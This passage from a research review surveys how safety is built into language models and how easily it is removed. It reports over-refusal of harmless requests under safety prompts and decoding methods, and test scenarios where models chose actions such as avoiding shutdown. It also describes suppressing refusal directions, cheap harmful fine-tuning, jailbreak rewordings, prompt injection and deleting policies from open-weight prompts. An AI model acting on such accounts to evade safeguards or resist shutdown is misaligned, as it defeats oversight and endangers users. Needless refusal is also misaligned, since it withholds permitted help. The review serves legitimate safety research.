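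The study did not equalise token counts, a flaw acknowledged in its appendix, so models that started earlier also trained on more safety material in total. Part of the benefit of starting at 0% could therefore come from quantity. But the same flaw makes the results for ordinary sampling more convincing, since the models that started at 20% or 60% did best with less material. The repeated measurements come from sampling each model five times, so they don't show how much a second pretraining run would have differed. Each run took six or seven days on 32 high-end chips, about 5,000 GPU-hours, which explains why researchers rarely repeat them.

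Starting early had little effect on helpfulness. Under ordinary sampling, the models that started early complied with harmless requests slightly more often. With SafeBeam, they refused them slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more helpful.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution, a statement of the values they wanted an assistant to have. They had another model use it to write first-person comments, averaging 53 tokens, on about a tenth of the pretraining documents. To keep the quantities equal, they trained one model on these comments throughout pretraining and a second on exactly the same comments only in midtraining, the closing stage of pretraining. The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens.

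Timing mattered for some propensities and not for others. The model trained on the comments from the start followed the constitution more closely and made safer choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training. The model that saw the comments only late showed no improvement on the dilemmas. This gap between early and late models was about 4 percentage points in a smaller pair and 19 in the larger pair. The late model resisted jailbreaks as well as the early one or better, and both beat models without the comments. Minder and colleagues suspect that recent exposure to the comments strengthens the refusals that post-training then builds.

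Two experiments with different designs give no reason to begin teaching refusal of harmful requests from the first token of pretraining, unless the developer also controls decoding. The experiments measured somewhat different things, because jailbreak tests bypass the behaviour without removing it, and the largest timing effects in the study by Sam and colleagues appeared only after further training. Minder and colleagues also found that the benefit shrank when post-training used ordinary answers instead of answers written in the voice of the comments. Pretraining therefore seems to prepare a character that post-training still has to connect to the assistant.

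### Good examples, and how cheaply bad ones undo them

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a different propensity in *Alignment Pretraining*. They asked whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI systems behaving badly. Each of their 4,174 test questions described a situation and offered two actions, one of which was bad but tempting, such as avoiding a shutdown.

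A model with 6.9 billion weights, pretrained on ordinary web text, chose the bad action on 45% of the main set of questions. The rate fell to 9% when the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems face similar situations and act well. On a second set of questions, for which they had generated no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Documents about misbehaving AI systems raised the rate on the main set to 51% but made no difference on the second set.

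Post-training reduced the differences but didn't remove them. When the prompt described the assistant as helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of programming and multiple-choice questions didn't bring the bad choices back. Adding the good examples only in the last 1% of training again worked nearly as well as including them throughout pretraining, with bad-choice rates after post-training of 15.2% and 13.2% respectively.

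Developers can therefore treat a finished model without pretraining it again. Based on the study's figures, generating the 500 million tokens of synthetic text for the late version would cost about $250. Training on them and an equal amount of ordinary text takes about 4 × 10^19 operations, or roughly $500 at the chip speed and rental price used above for restoring filtered knowledge. Capability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points on average.

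If a developer can shift a model's propensities for several hundred dollars at the end of training, so can anyone who has the weights. Tice and colleagues found that inserting bad examples late in training also made models worse, and that some of this damage survived post-training. Earlier researchers had found that fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad answer can make it behave badly in general, an effect called emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues tried this much shorter method too, fine-tuning their models on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice. Every model became broadly misaligned, including those pretrained on good examples, and no kind of pretraining gave consistent protection.

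The same behaviour thus survived training on hundreds of millions of tokens of harmless data, but not training on a small set of bad advice. The outcome depends on whether the new data trains the model against the old behaviour, which harmless data mostly doesn't do.

Whether safe behaviour survives even harmless further training may depend on the training method. *Alignment Pretraining* did not include the reinforcement learning that developers now use to teach models to reason. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes the evidence on whether the effects survive such training as mixed. In one study it reviews, the effects of training on documents about a constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. In another, the effects tended to disappear during training for reasoning, and there was no clear improvement on realistic conversations or tasks.

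### Suppressing the refusal direction

Direction ablation, which needs no training, works well on models that learned to refuse in post-training. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues tested it on six of the models released by Maini's team and four other open-weight models in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025). They gave each model 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, both before and after the ablation.

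The edit removed many refusals from the models pretrained on unchanged data or on safe pages alone. It also removed many from the model trained on safe and rewritten pages, although before the edit that model had refused more harmful requests than any other version. Adding either tags or refusal dialogues to the rewritten pages made the refusals more durable. The model trained with safe pages, rewritten pages, tags and refusal dialogues hardly changed.

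Agnihotri and colleagues attribute this to how widely each kind of training spreads the signs of harm through the model's internal activity. A model that has learned only a style of refusing may encode it in a single direction. Training on several kinds of safety material should give the model several ways to recognise harm, so removing one direction would leave the others. Other researchers have built redundant refusals in post-training based on the same idea.

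They also conclude that training on refusals alone is easy to neutralise, but they didn't test a model trained that way. The model trained on refusal dialogues was also trained on safe and rewritten pages, and it resisted the edit fairly well. The experiment does support the claim that rewritten pages are not enough without tags or refusals.

The study used only fifty requests and reports no error bars. If a model refused 45 of them, its true refusal rate could plausibly lie between about 79% and 96%, so modest differences between versions mean little. The judge, a GPT-5 model, agreed closely with human raters on a small subset, but it decided only whether a response was a refusal. A model with 1.7 billion weights may fail to refuse and still give no useful help. The most protected model had also seen tagged examples in post-training, so it is hard to attribute the whole effect to pretraining.

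A bigger worry is that the edit itself may have been weak. It had no effect on the Qwen3 model with 14 billion weights, which has no known safety pretraining of this kind, yet other researchers got harmful answers from a smaller Qwen3 model by direction ablation when testing ABS-Align. The difference could be due to how Agnihotri and colleagues found their direction. The original method uses the difference between the model's average activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. Agnihotri and colleagues say they first subtracted each group's own average, which removes exactly that difference, and then took the direction in which the remaining activity varies most. That direction may overlap with refusal, as it evidently did on Llama 3.3, but it doesn't have to.

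They also tried only this one edit. Carlini and colleagues' advice to design attacks against the particular defence applies here, because an attacker who knew that a model had several refusal pathways would look for several directions. The near-perfect result for the full combination is promising, but the test was weak. Estimating how much effort removal takes would require a search over directions, with more requests and a measure of how useful the answers are.

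### Training on harmful examples

*Deep Ignorance* reports the more demanding test in its appendix, using two of the same 1.7-billion-weight models. One was pretrained on unfiltered data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. After the usual post-training, both were fine-tuned for five passes over 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers, then graded on 250 new requests.

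The filtered versions were only slightly more resistant on average, and not consistently. They were considerably easier to bypass with a prompt that contained several examples of an assistant complying. Across the attacks as a whole, extra post-training by circuit breaking protected the models much better than filtering did, but filtering protected them better for hazardous biology.

This attack takes little compute. If the examples averaged 500 tokens, the whole run would have taken about 10^17 operations, which a chip sustaining 100 trillion a second would finish in under 20 minutes. Pretraining the same model takes about 60,000 times as many operations. That ratio should discourage developers who hoped that safety taught over hundreds of billions of tokens would take a comparable amount of training to remove.

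The test doesn't show whether the full recipe would resist removal, though. *Deep Ignorance* describes its model as filtered and doesn't mention refusal dialogues, moral education or tags. Safe pages alone were also the weakest version in the original study. None of these studies took a model trained with the full recipe and fine-tuned it on harmful examples, but the results for emergent misalignment suggest that its safety behaviour would probably not resist that fine-tuning well.

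### Can a model be too innocent?

Removing harmful text from the training data could make a model less safe. Maini and colleagues suggest this is because a model that has never seen harmful text fails to learn how to respond to it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a more specific explanation in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* and tested it by deliberately adding bad data.

Their account starts from the fact that a model has to represent far more concepts than it has separate dimensions for, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define

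entanglement of a concept = its largest overlap with any other concept

where the overlap between two directions runs from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (the same line). In a very small artificial model, a concept that was rare in the training data was highly entangled, and became less so as the researchers added examples. If toxicity is rare in the training data, then, its direction may be mixed up with unrelated concepts, and any attempt to suppress it would damage those too.

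To test this on language, they trained models with 1 billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The share of 4chan posts ranged from 0 to 25% across the models. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which pushes a model's internal activity away from toxicity while it writes. The table shows the models' toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, when given prompts that mention minorities and other groups.

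| Method | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| An instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on ordinary conversations | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any method was applied, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, but every method made it less toxic than the clean model. Weak steering left the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering left the clean one, and did much less damage to its ability to predict ordinary text. The benefit of steering began to shrink once 4chan made up more than about 10% of the training data, and Li and colleagues warn that the best share will differ for other models.

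In a test on 200 harmful requests, adversarial suffixes succeeded about 80% of the time on both models without steering. With strong steering, they succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Filtering did succeed in biology, and *Deep Ignorance* proposes that its success depends on what the developer wants to suppress. Precise facts come from a small set of documents, and a model that hasn't read them can't work them out. A propensity, such as using toxic language or trying to comply with a harmful request, needs no precise knowledge, so it can emerge from almost any training data. Filtering then removes examples that would have helped the model recognise the behaviour, but leaves it able to produce that behaviour.

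The difference also makes sense in terms of how much work removal takes. An attacker who wants to restore willingness needs only enough examples to change a choice that the model can already make either way. The examples don't have to be about the subject in question, and the attacker doesn't have to supply any missing facts.

Results from Tice and colleagues complicate the proposal. Filtering out most text about AI systems lowered the rate of bad choices from 45% to 31%, so filtering can improve how a model tends to behave. But adding examples of good behaviour worked much better and made the filtering almost redundant. Surprisingly, the model trained on stories of misbehaving AI systems behaved better after post-training than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest this may be for the reason Li and colleagues gave, that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train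 out of it.

*Deep Ignorance* makes a proposal about how long protection lasts under attack, not how well a model behaves beforehand, so a drop from 45% to 31% doesn't refute it. The proposal hasn't had a clean test either, because the biology results come from models with 6.9 billion weights and a filter for one narrow subject, while the compliance results come from models a quarter of that size and a broad filter for harm. A clean test would need to filter for both biology and general harm in one model, then attack both protections in the same way.

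For open-weight models, the advice to include bad data carries a risk that is easy to miss in the steering experiments. Steering happens while the model runs, so a user who downloads the weights can leave it out, and would then have the model that scores 49.5, not the one that scores 41.4. A direction that makes toxicity easy to suppress should also make it easy to amplify. The effects of training on preferred answers are stored in the weights, but an attacker can remove them by fine-tuning, and the more the model has learned about toxicity, the more toxic behaviour the attacker can recover.

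## How much safety can text in the prompt carry?

A developer can also change how a model behaves without training it, by putting instructions in the system prompt. These alter the model's internal activity but not its weights. In terms of probability, the developer replaces

P(answer | request) with P(answer | policy, request)

and the change lasts only as long as the policy is in the text. Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, observe that the gains from such text "disappear when the context tokens are gone".

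Even a pretrained model responds to a prompt that shows a polite and careful assistant, because the transcript is likely to continue that way. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) used such a prompt to make a language model act as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. A few words can have a large effect, as with the apologies that Qi and colleagues put at the start of pretrained models' answers. But a pretrained model doesn't treat a rule in the prompt as binding, and it will break the rule if the user's message makes that the likelier continuation. Post-training gives the rule more weight, though how much more depends on the training.

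An experiment at OpenAI shows this dependence. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a copy of GPT-5-Mini to prioritise the system prompt over the user's text. The training tasks used simple rules that a program could check, such as never writing a certain word or keeping a PIN secret, and left out jailbreaks. When the researchers then added a written safety policy to the system prompt, the trained copy was safer in every category of disallowed content than the original model, whether or not the original had the same policy. Unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%, and the answers remained about as helpful.

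### The same model with and without a policy

xAI relied heavily on the system prompt to make its hosted model Grok 4 safe, adding a refusal policy and a warning about jailbreaks on top of safety training (*Grok 4 Model Card*, 2025). With these in place, the model answered at most 1% of several thousand harmful requests, even when testers added jailbreaks, but it carried out 14% of the harmful tasks in a test where it could use tools. xAI writes that the policy greatly reduces harmful answers, but the card doesn't report rates without it, so readers can't tell how much of the safety came from the prompt.

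*PsychoSafe* (2026) tested one model, with and without a safety prompt, on harmful requests reworded in many ways. The most effective rewording, which presented the request as a logical argument, got the model to comply 59.3% of the time with no system prompt and 46.2% with a safety prompt. Averaged over all the rewordings, the model with the safety prompt complied 19.0% of the time. Fine-tuning it on example refusals reduced that average to 0.0%.

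Safety prompts did even less in *MCP-SafetyBench* (2025), which tested 13 models on 20 types of attack in tasks that involve outside tools and found no consistent benefit. The largest fall in any model's attack success rate was 9 percentage points, and no model improved on more than 60% of the attack types.

The company Reflection got much better results with a narrower policy, which tells the model to take instructions only from the user and to treat other material it reads as data. The policy is meant to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read while working for someone else, such as an email. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 11 open-weight models with and without the policy, on one test with 949 attacks per model and another with 560. The table shows attack success for five of the models, including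 Reflection's Beam.

| Model | First test, no policy | With policy | Second test, no policy | With policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |

The policy did little to reduce the models' usefulness. Without attacks, the share of ordinary tasks that the 11 models completed changed by between −5.2 and +6.6 percentage points. A single task on the second test accounts for 1.7 points.

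All of these attacks used the same message, and the policy describes almost exactly that kind. *MCP-SafetyBench* used 20 types of attack, which probably explains much of the difference. Reflection warns that its results don't cover attackers who adapt to the policy.

Safety prompts can also make a model refuse harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) gave two OpenAI models 100 harmless questions that touched on sensitive subjects. Adding a safety prompt raised refusals from 4.7% to 11.7% for gpt-oss-20b and from 2.3% to 13.3% for GPT-5.2. Training a model to obey system text carries the same risk. When Guo and colleagues left out the training tasks that penalise needless refusals, the average safety score rose from 0.957 to 0.974, but helpfulness fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

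### Leaving the text out

Whoever runs the model can delete the policy from the prompt with almost no effort. This saves a little compute, since a model with 8 billion weights uses about 8 × 10^12 operations each time it processes a 500-token policy. Deleting the policy doesn't reduce the model's abilities, though the model loses any useful guidance the text contained.

Only the provider can edit a hosted model's built-in system prompt, but a single employee may be able to do it. In February 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that someone at xAI had added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of the company's founders, said the employee hadn't asked anyone for confirmation. Users could see the change because xAI lets the public read its system prompts, and the company reversed it after they noticed.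 Making the same change by fine-tuning the weights would have been slower and much harder for outsiders to spot.

Many providers also let business customers write their own instructions. xAI, for example, lets customers who build on Grok 4 write custom system prompts, so its testers tried putting jailbreaks there too. With xAI's safeguards in place, the model answered 1% of harmful requests in that test. Reflection tried ten hostile instructions, such as telling the model to ignore its safety training, in the system or developer text of open-weight models. It reports that these instructions may reduce Beam's refusals more than web search access does.

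Training models to obey system text strengthens the provider's policy on a hosted model. But on an open-weight model the user writes the system prompt, so the same training could help someone who fills it with harmful instructions. None of the comparisons above measures how large this effect is.

### When later text outweighs the policy

A user who can't delete the policy can still try to override it. The system prompt and the user's message reach the model as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each part begins. The basic design of a language model doesn't make it give either part priority, so developers have to train it to do so. They call the intended order an instruction hierarchy. The hierarchy determines which of two conflicting instructions the model should follow, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes this from ordinary instruction following, which concerns whether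 a model obeys a given instruction at all.

OpenAI's version has four ranks, with the system prompt at the top, then the developer's text, the user's text and the output of tools. Guo and colleagues define it as a set of permitted answers that shrinks as the model goes down the ranks:

new permitted set = answers in the old set that also satisfy the next instruction

If no answer satisfies both instructions, the set of allowed answers stays the same and the model ignores the lower-ranked instruction. Suppose the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN. The model can still grant a user's request for a reply in French, because it can answer in French without revealing the PIN. But it ignores a request for the PIN itself, because no answer can satisfy both instructions. Under this definition, many bypasses happen because the model ranks instructions incorrectly. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies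 at Inference Time* (2026) describes how a model can internally give a user's unsafe request too much weight, so that the request overrides a system prompt that should have ruled it out.

Models differ greatly in how well they keep to the order. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) gave eight models conflicting instructions from the system prompt and the user, on harmless matters such as formatting and style. Some models favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and others favoured neither. In a closer study of four conflicts, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights followed the system prompt only 13.2% of the time. The researchers could predict from the model's internal activity which instruction it would follow, and they raised the figure to 53.0% by shifting that activity in a chosen direction. They leave open whether the same mechanism decides conflicts over safety.

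GPT-5-Mini performed much better to begin with. The table shows how often it obeyed the higher-ranking instruction on OpenAI's internal test of conflicts in long conversations, before and after Guo and colleagues trained it.

| Conflict | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer against user | 83% | 95% |
| System prompt against developer | 86% | 86% |

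The unchanged last row matters for providers whose customers write their own instructions, because it covers cases where those instructions contradict the provider's policy.

Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, usually with a shared bounty of $510 for each combination of model and type of task. The attackers could revise their attempts as often as they liked. They broke the original model's rules in 36.2% of tasks, after an average of 33 attempts per task, and the trained model's in 11.7%, after an average of 52. When a second copy of the model checked each answer, the rate fell to 7.1%. The training had covered the same kinds of task, so the attackers might have done better on kinds it didn't cover. The training also made the model's answers slightly less preferred: they won 66% of comparisons with those of an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

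This ranking is difficult to teach when language models do the grading. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models that judge other models' answers, and found that they tend to prefer answers that obey the user and violate the system prompt. When the two conflicted, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who used their judgments as rewards could train a model to put the user above the system prompt. Guo and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing rules that a short program could check.

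### From prompt to weights

If a policy works in the prompt, a developer can train the model to behave as if the policy were always there. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* introduced this method as context distillation. Its motive was practical, since a long prompt takes up space that the conversation needs and costs compute on every request. The method trains the model to make

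KL divergence between the original model's predictions with the prompt and the new model's predictions without it

as small as possible, so that the new model no longer needs the prompt. Snell and colleagues extended the method to reasoning. They had a model work through a task with instructions and a scratch-pad, then trained it to give the same final answer with neither.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, trained the new model on answers it wrote itself without the prompt, using the probabilities the prompted model would have given each token. The new model therefore learns to correct its own mistakes, whereas in the older method it learns from answers the prompted model wrote. One of their tests used a safety prompt for recognising hate speech, with 500 test items.

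| Model | No prompt | With prompt | Older distillation | New distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The distilled models did better without the prompt than the originals did with it. Part of the gain may come from their training on examples of the same task. Recognising hate speech is also different from refusing to write it, so the accuracies don't show how well a refusal policy would transfer.

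Moving the prompt took 50 training steps, each on 128 answers of at most 512 tokens. For the largest model, this required at most about 3 × 10^17 operations, including writing and scoring the answers. That is less than half the compute of the longest harmful fine-tuning runs in Zloczower and colleagues' tests of refusal defences.

*When Context Returns* (2026) found that, in several fields, models trained to work without a prompt did worse when it was restored. An additional training objective reduced the damage in 12 of 14 cases. A developer who has moved a policy into the weights therefore has reason to test the model before also keeping the policy in the prompt for extra protection.

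Deliberative alignment applies a similar idea to models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits it as the first method to align such models using selected examples of reasoning. According to *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the method started from the observation that stronger reasoning models give safer answers when they can consult a safety policy. But including the whole policy in every prompt is slow, and the model may overlook the relevant rule, so developers train it to recall and apply the rules itself. *STAR-1* (2025) built an open version with a separate policy for each of eight kinds of harm, and had a model reason through 41,000 harmful instructions, each shown with the matching policy.

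Reflection used a variant of deliberative alignment for Beam. A model received the company's safety policy in its system prompt along with a request, and wrote several candidate answers with reasoning. A judge model discarded answers that complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. A separate model then rewrote the remaining reasoning to weigh safety principles in general terms instead of reciting the policy. Reflection then removed the policy from the system prompt and trained on the remaining examples. Context distillation copies the prompted model's mistakes, but this procedure lets the developer filter out many of them before training.

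The choice suits an open-weight model, since anyone who downloads Beam gets the trained behaviour whether or not they know the policy exists. But Reflection left its defence against prompt injection in the prompt, which is part of the software it supplies for running Beam as an agent. Someone who runs an agent usually wants to keep that defence because it protects them from other people. They may have a strong motive to delete a refusal policy, since it restricts what they can do in order to protect others.

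### Does moving the policy make it harder to remove?

Once the policy is in the weights, deleting the text no longer removes the behaviour, and an attacker has to change the model or find a bypass. This makes the behaviour harder to remove, but only as hard as other post-trained behaviour, which can take very little effort. Developers need to know whether safety learned by reasoning about a policy survives harmful fine-tuning better than ordinary refusal training does.

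The safety chapter of Beam's report covers jailbreaks, hostile system prompts and compressed versions of the model, but no attempt to remove the safeguards by fine-tuning, even though Reflection offers Beam as a base for fine-tuning. The report does show that later training with no harmful aim can shift safety behaviour. When Reflection combined a model trained for safety with one trained for general ability, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4% relative to their earlier level, while compliance with harmless ones rose by 9.9%.

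The closest evidence comes from *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026), which studied how different kinds of training produce refusals. It compared ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on reasoning that justifies a safety decision, and training on preferred answers, using three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. Training on reasoning changed how all three models computed refusals. But no method achieved everything the researchers wanted: refusal that doesn't depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small, targeted edits can correct. If a developer can correct an open-weight model's refusals with such edits, an attacker may also be able to use them to suppress refusals.

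Safety behaviour trained into the weights can still depend on the surrounding text. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tested reasoning models after safety fine-tuning, with and without a fixed template around the request. Across three tests, a 4-billion-weight model with ordinary fine-tuning resisted an average of 94.8% of attacks with the template and 79.0% without it. On the hardest test, the rate fell from 91.1% to 66.5%. The model had apparently learned to treat the template as part of the signal to refuse, and anyone who runs the weights can leave the template out.

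*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* adds that models can retain unsafe behaviour they had before deliberative alignment. If so, an attacker may only have to bring that behaviour back, as with ordinary refusal training. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same policy, each by a different method (distillation, training on reasoning or ordinary refusal examples), then give every copy the same harmful fine-tuning.

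## What safety can the decoding step provide, and who can switch it off?

A policy in the prompt works only if the model follows it. Decoding comes after the model's calculation, so a developer can use it to reject words that the model was about to produce.

The model's probabilities for the next token start out as scores, known as logits. The softmax function converts them:

probability of a token = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens

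If there were only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling picks one at random, often from a shortlist of the most probable. Beam search extends several unfinished answers at once and ranks each by the product of its tokens' probabilities.

### Discarding the riskier half

SafeBeam is a modified beam search for models that have learned during pretraining to predict a harmfulness tag in unsafe text. Sam and colleagues ran it with ten unfinished answers of up to 256 tokens. At each step, the procedure

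1. extends each unfinished answer with several likely next tokens, which creates a larger pool of candidates;
2. runs the model on each candidate to find the probability that the tag comes next;
3. discards the half of the pool with the highest tag probabilities;
4. keeps the ten most probable of the remaining candidates.

In this invented example, SafeBeam keeps two answers instead of ten. Someone has asked for help with insurance fraud, and the pool contains four candidates.

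| Candidate | Probability of the text so far | Probability that the tag comes next |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure, first" | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| "Sure, you" | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| "I can't" | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| "I understand" | 0.08 | 0.03 |

Ordinary beam search would keep the two answers that begin with "Sure". SafeBeam discards them because they have the highest tag probabilities, and continues with the other two. A weakness of this rule is that it only compares candidates with each other. If all four had begun to comply, SafeBeam would still have kept two. On a harmless request, it discards half the pool even if every tag probability is tiny.

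The charts in *Safety Pretraining* show how much SafeBeam adds. Maini and colleagues measured these attack success rates:

| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After post-training | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After fine-tuning on maths | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

The paper's text gives a rate of 44% for the ordinary model and 11% for the safety-pretrained model straight after pretraining, but the lower figure depends on SafeBeam. With ordinary decoding, safety pretraining cut the rate by about a third, rather than the three-quarters these figures suggest. The charts also put the ordinary model at 1.6% before the maths training, so its rate rose by far more than the near-quadrupling reported in the text.

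SafeBeam appears to account for a 14.7-percentage-point reduction after the maths training. However, the same 23.0% appears in a chart of models trained without tags (the text gives 20.0%), so the last two columns may compare two different models. If so, the 14.7 points would be the combined effect of the tags and SafeBeam.

SafeBeam keeps ten answers after discarding half the pool, so it needs at least 20 candidates, and it runs the model on each one. Every token of the answer therefore takes at least 20 times as much computation as in ordinary sampling. The user's wait may grow by less, because a chip can process the candidates at the same time.

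In return, SafeBeam always gives the same answer to the same request, so an attacker can't repeat a request until a harmful answer comes up.

### Subtracting an unsafe model

Contrastive decoding doesn't need a tag. It runs a second model, deliberately unsafe, alongside the first and subtracts its scores:

new score = safe model's score − α × unsafe model's score

The number α sets how much of the unsafe model's score the decoder subtracts from the safe model's score. Suppose the safe model gives "Sure" a score of 5 and "Sorry" a score of 4, while the unsafe model gives them 6 and 1. With α at 0.5, the new scores are 2 and 3.5, so "Sorry" now scores higher.

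The subtraction also penalises correct words that both models score highly. After "The capital of France is", both models might give "Paris" a score of 10, while "banana" gets −2 from the safe model and −5 from the unsafe one. With α at 1, "Paris" then scores 0 and "banana" scores 3.

*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights, using a version without safeguards as the unsafe model. Raising α from 0 to 1 cut the share of harmful responses from 12.28% to 6.55%. But among answers that had needed no correction, the share that a judge model preferred to GPT-4o's fell from 64.5% to almost zero. The method also roughly doubles the compute, because the unsafe model is as large as the original.

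Other ways of changing the scores have a similar problem. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compared several on the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. The table shows the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak, the share of safe requests that the model refused, and a rating of its conversations from 1 to 10.

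| Decoding method | Attack success | Safe requests refused | Conversation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 21.0% | 8.0% | 6.01 |
| SafeDecoding | 1.5% | 80.8% | 5.72 |
| ROSE | 1.0% | 43.2% | 4.14 |
| Self-CD | 12.5% | 11.6% | 3.98 |

SafeDecoding stopped nearly all the attacks, but it also made the model refuse four-fifths of the safe requests, which were chosen to sound dangerous. Self-CD was designed to reduce needless refusals but slightly increased them. Zhao and colleagues were promoting a rival method that changes the weights, so they had little reason to find the best settings for these three methods.

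### Going back when an answer turns harmful

Most answers need no correction, so Hu and colleagues' own method, CARE, intervenes only when a separate guard model flags the text as unsafe. The guard checks the request and the answer so far after every 20 tokens, while the program withholds the latest 40 tokens from the user. If the guard flags the text, the program deletes the withheld tokens, returns the model to its earlier state and has it write the passage again, up to five times. The program can't retract earlier tokens because they have already reached the user.

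The rewriting can use any decoding method. Hu and colleagues also tried having the model replace the deleted passage with a brief apology and self-criticism, then continue from there. The last column shows users' average wait, measured in tokens.

| Method | Harmful responses | Quality | Waiting time in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive decoding throughout | 6.55% | near 0 | |
| Rollback, then ordinary sampling | 10.06% | 58.3% | 66 |
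| Rollback, then contrastive decoding | 4.57% | 49.6% | 58 |
| One rollback, then contrastive decoding to the end | 3.54% | 45.4% | 40 |
| Rollback, then self-criticism | 4.53% | 56.0% | 57 |

Restricting contrastive decoding to the passages that the guard flagged restored most of the lost quality and also made the answers safer. Self-criticism was just as safe and reduced quality less. Much of its effect came from the opening apology. Inserting only that apology and letting the model continue reduced harmful responses to 6.09%, which fits the evidence that a model's first few words largely determine whether it refuses.

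Every answer begins with a wait of 40 tokens, so an average wait of 57 tokens means about 0.4 rewrites per answer. This figure excludes the guard model's time and compute. Holding back more text makes the method safer, because the program can return to an earlier point in the answer. Harmful responses fell to about 1% when the average wait reached 120 tokens, but quality also declined. Allowing more rewrites of a short passage helped much less, and the share of harmful responses levelled off at around 4.5%.

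A guard model can also end the answer when it finds something unsafe. This kind of output classifier is easier to run than CARE, but each false alarm cuts off the rest of a harmless answer, whereas CARE only rewrites a passage. Sam and colleagues describe a version that needs no second model. If the model itself produces the harmfulness tag, the program ends the answer and shows a stock refusal.

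Outsiders can't easily tell how much safety an output classifier adds. For example, FAR.AI searched for universal jailbreaks through the providers' paid services, so its cost estimates reflect both the model's own refusals and any classifier that was running.

### Looking ahead

It is hard to judge an unfinished answer. One that begins "Making a bomb" could go on to give instructions or a warning. Huang, Sengupta and colleagues (2024), in *DeAL*, deal with this by having the model write a short continuation for each likely next token. A reward model, trained on human preferences, then rates the result. The program picks the token with the highest

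log(probability of the answer so far) + λ × reward after looking ahead

where the answer so far includes the candidate token, and λ sets how much the reward counts.

Huang and colleagues tested this on MPT-7B-instruct, an older open-weight model, and had people judge the answers. On a set of harmful questions, 43% of its answers were harmless with ordinary decoding, 63% with a safety prompt, and 100% with a reward for harmlessness. But on a separate set of ordinary requests, the same reward cut the share of helpful answers from 33% to 23%. A reward model trained on both harmlessness and helpfulness raised that share to 67% and kept every answer to the harmful questions harmless.

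The timing of the rating also mattered. When the program instead generated several complete answers and picked the one rated most harmless, only 40% of the chosen answers were harmless, because there was often no good answer to choose from.

The search also worked fairly well when an attacker forced the answer to begin as if the model were complying. With the search, 73% of answers were harmless, compared with 17% with ordinary decoding and 20% with a safety prompt. Huang and colleagues call this a preliminary test against a weak attack.

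They acknowledge that the method is slower. In another of their experiments, the program considered ten candidate tokens at each step and looked 32 tokens ahead from each, so the model wrote up to 320 extra tokens for each one it kept. A provider could reduce the delay by using a smaller model to look ahead.

### Who controls the decoder

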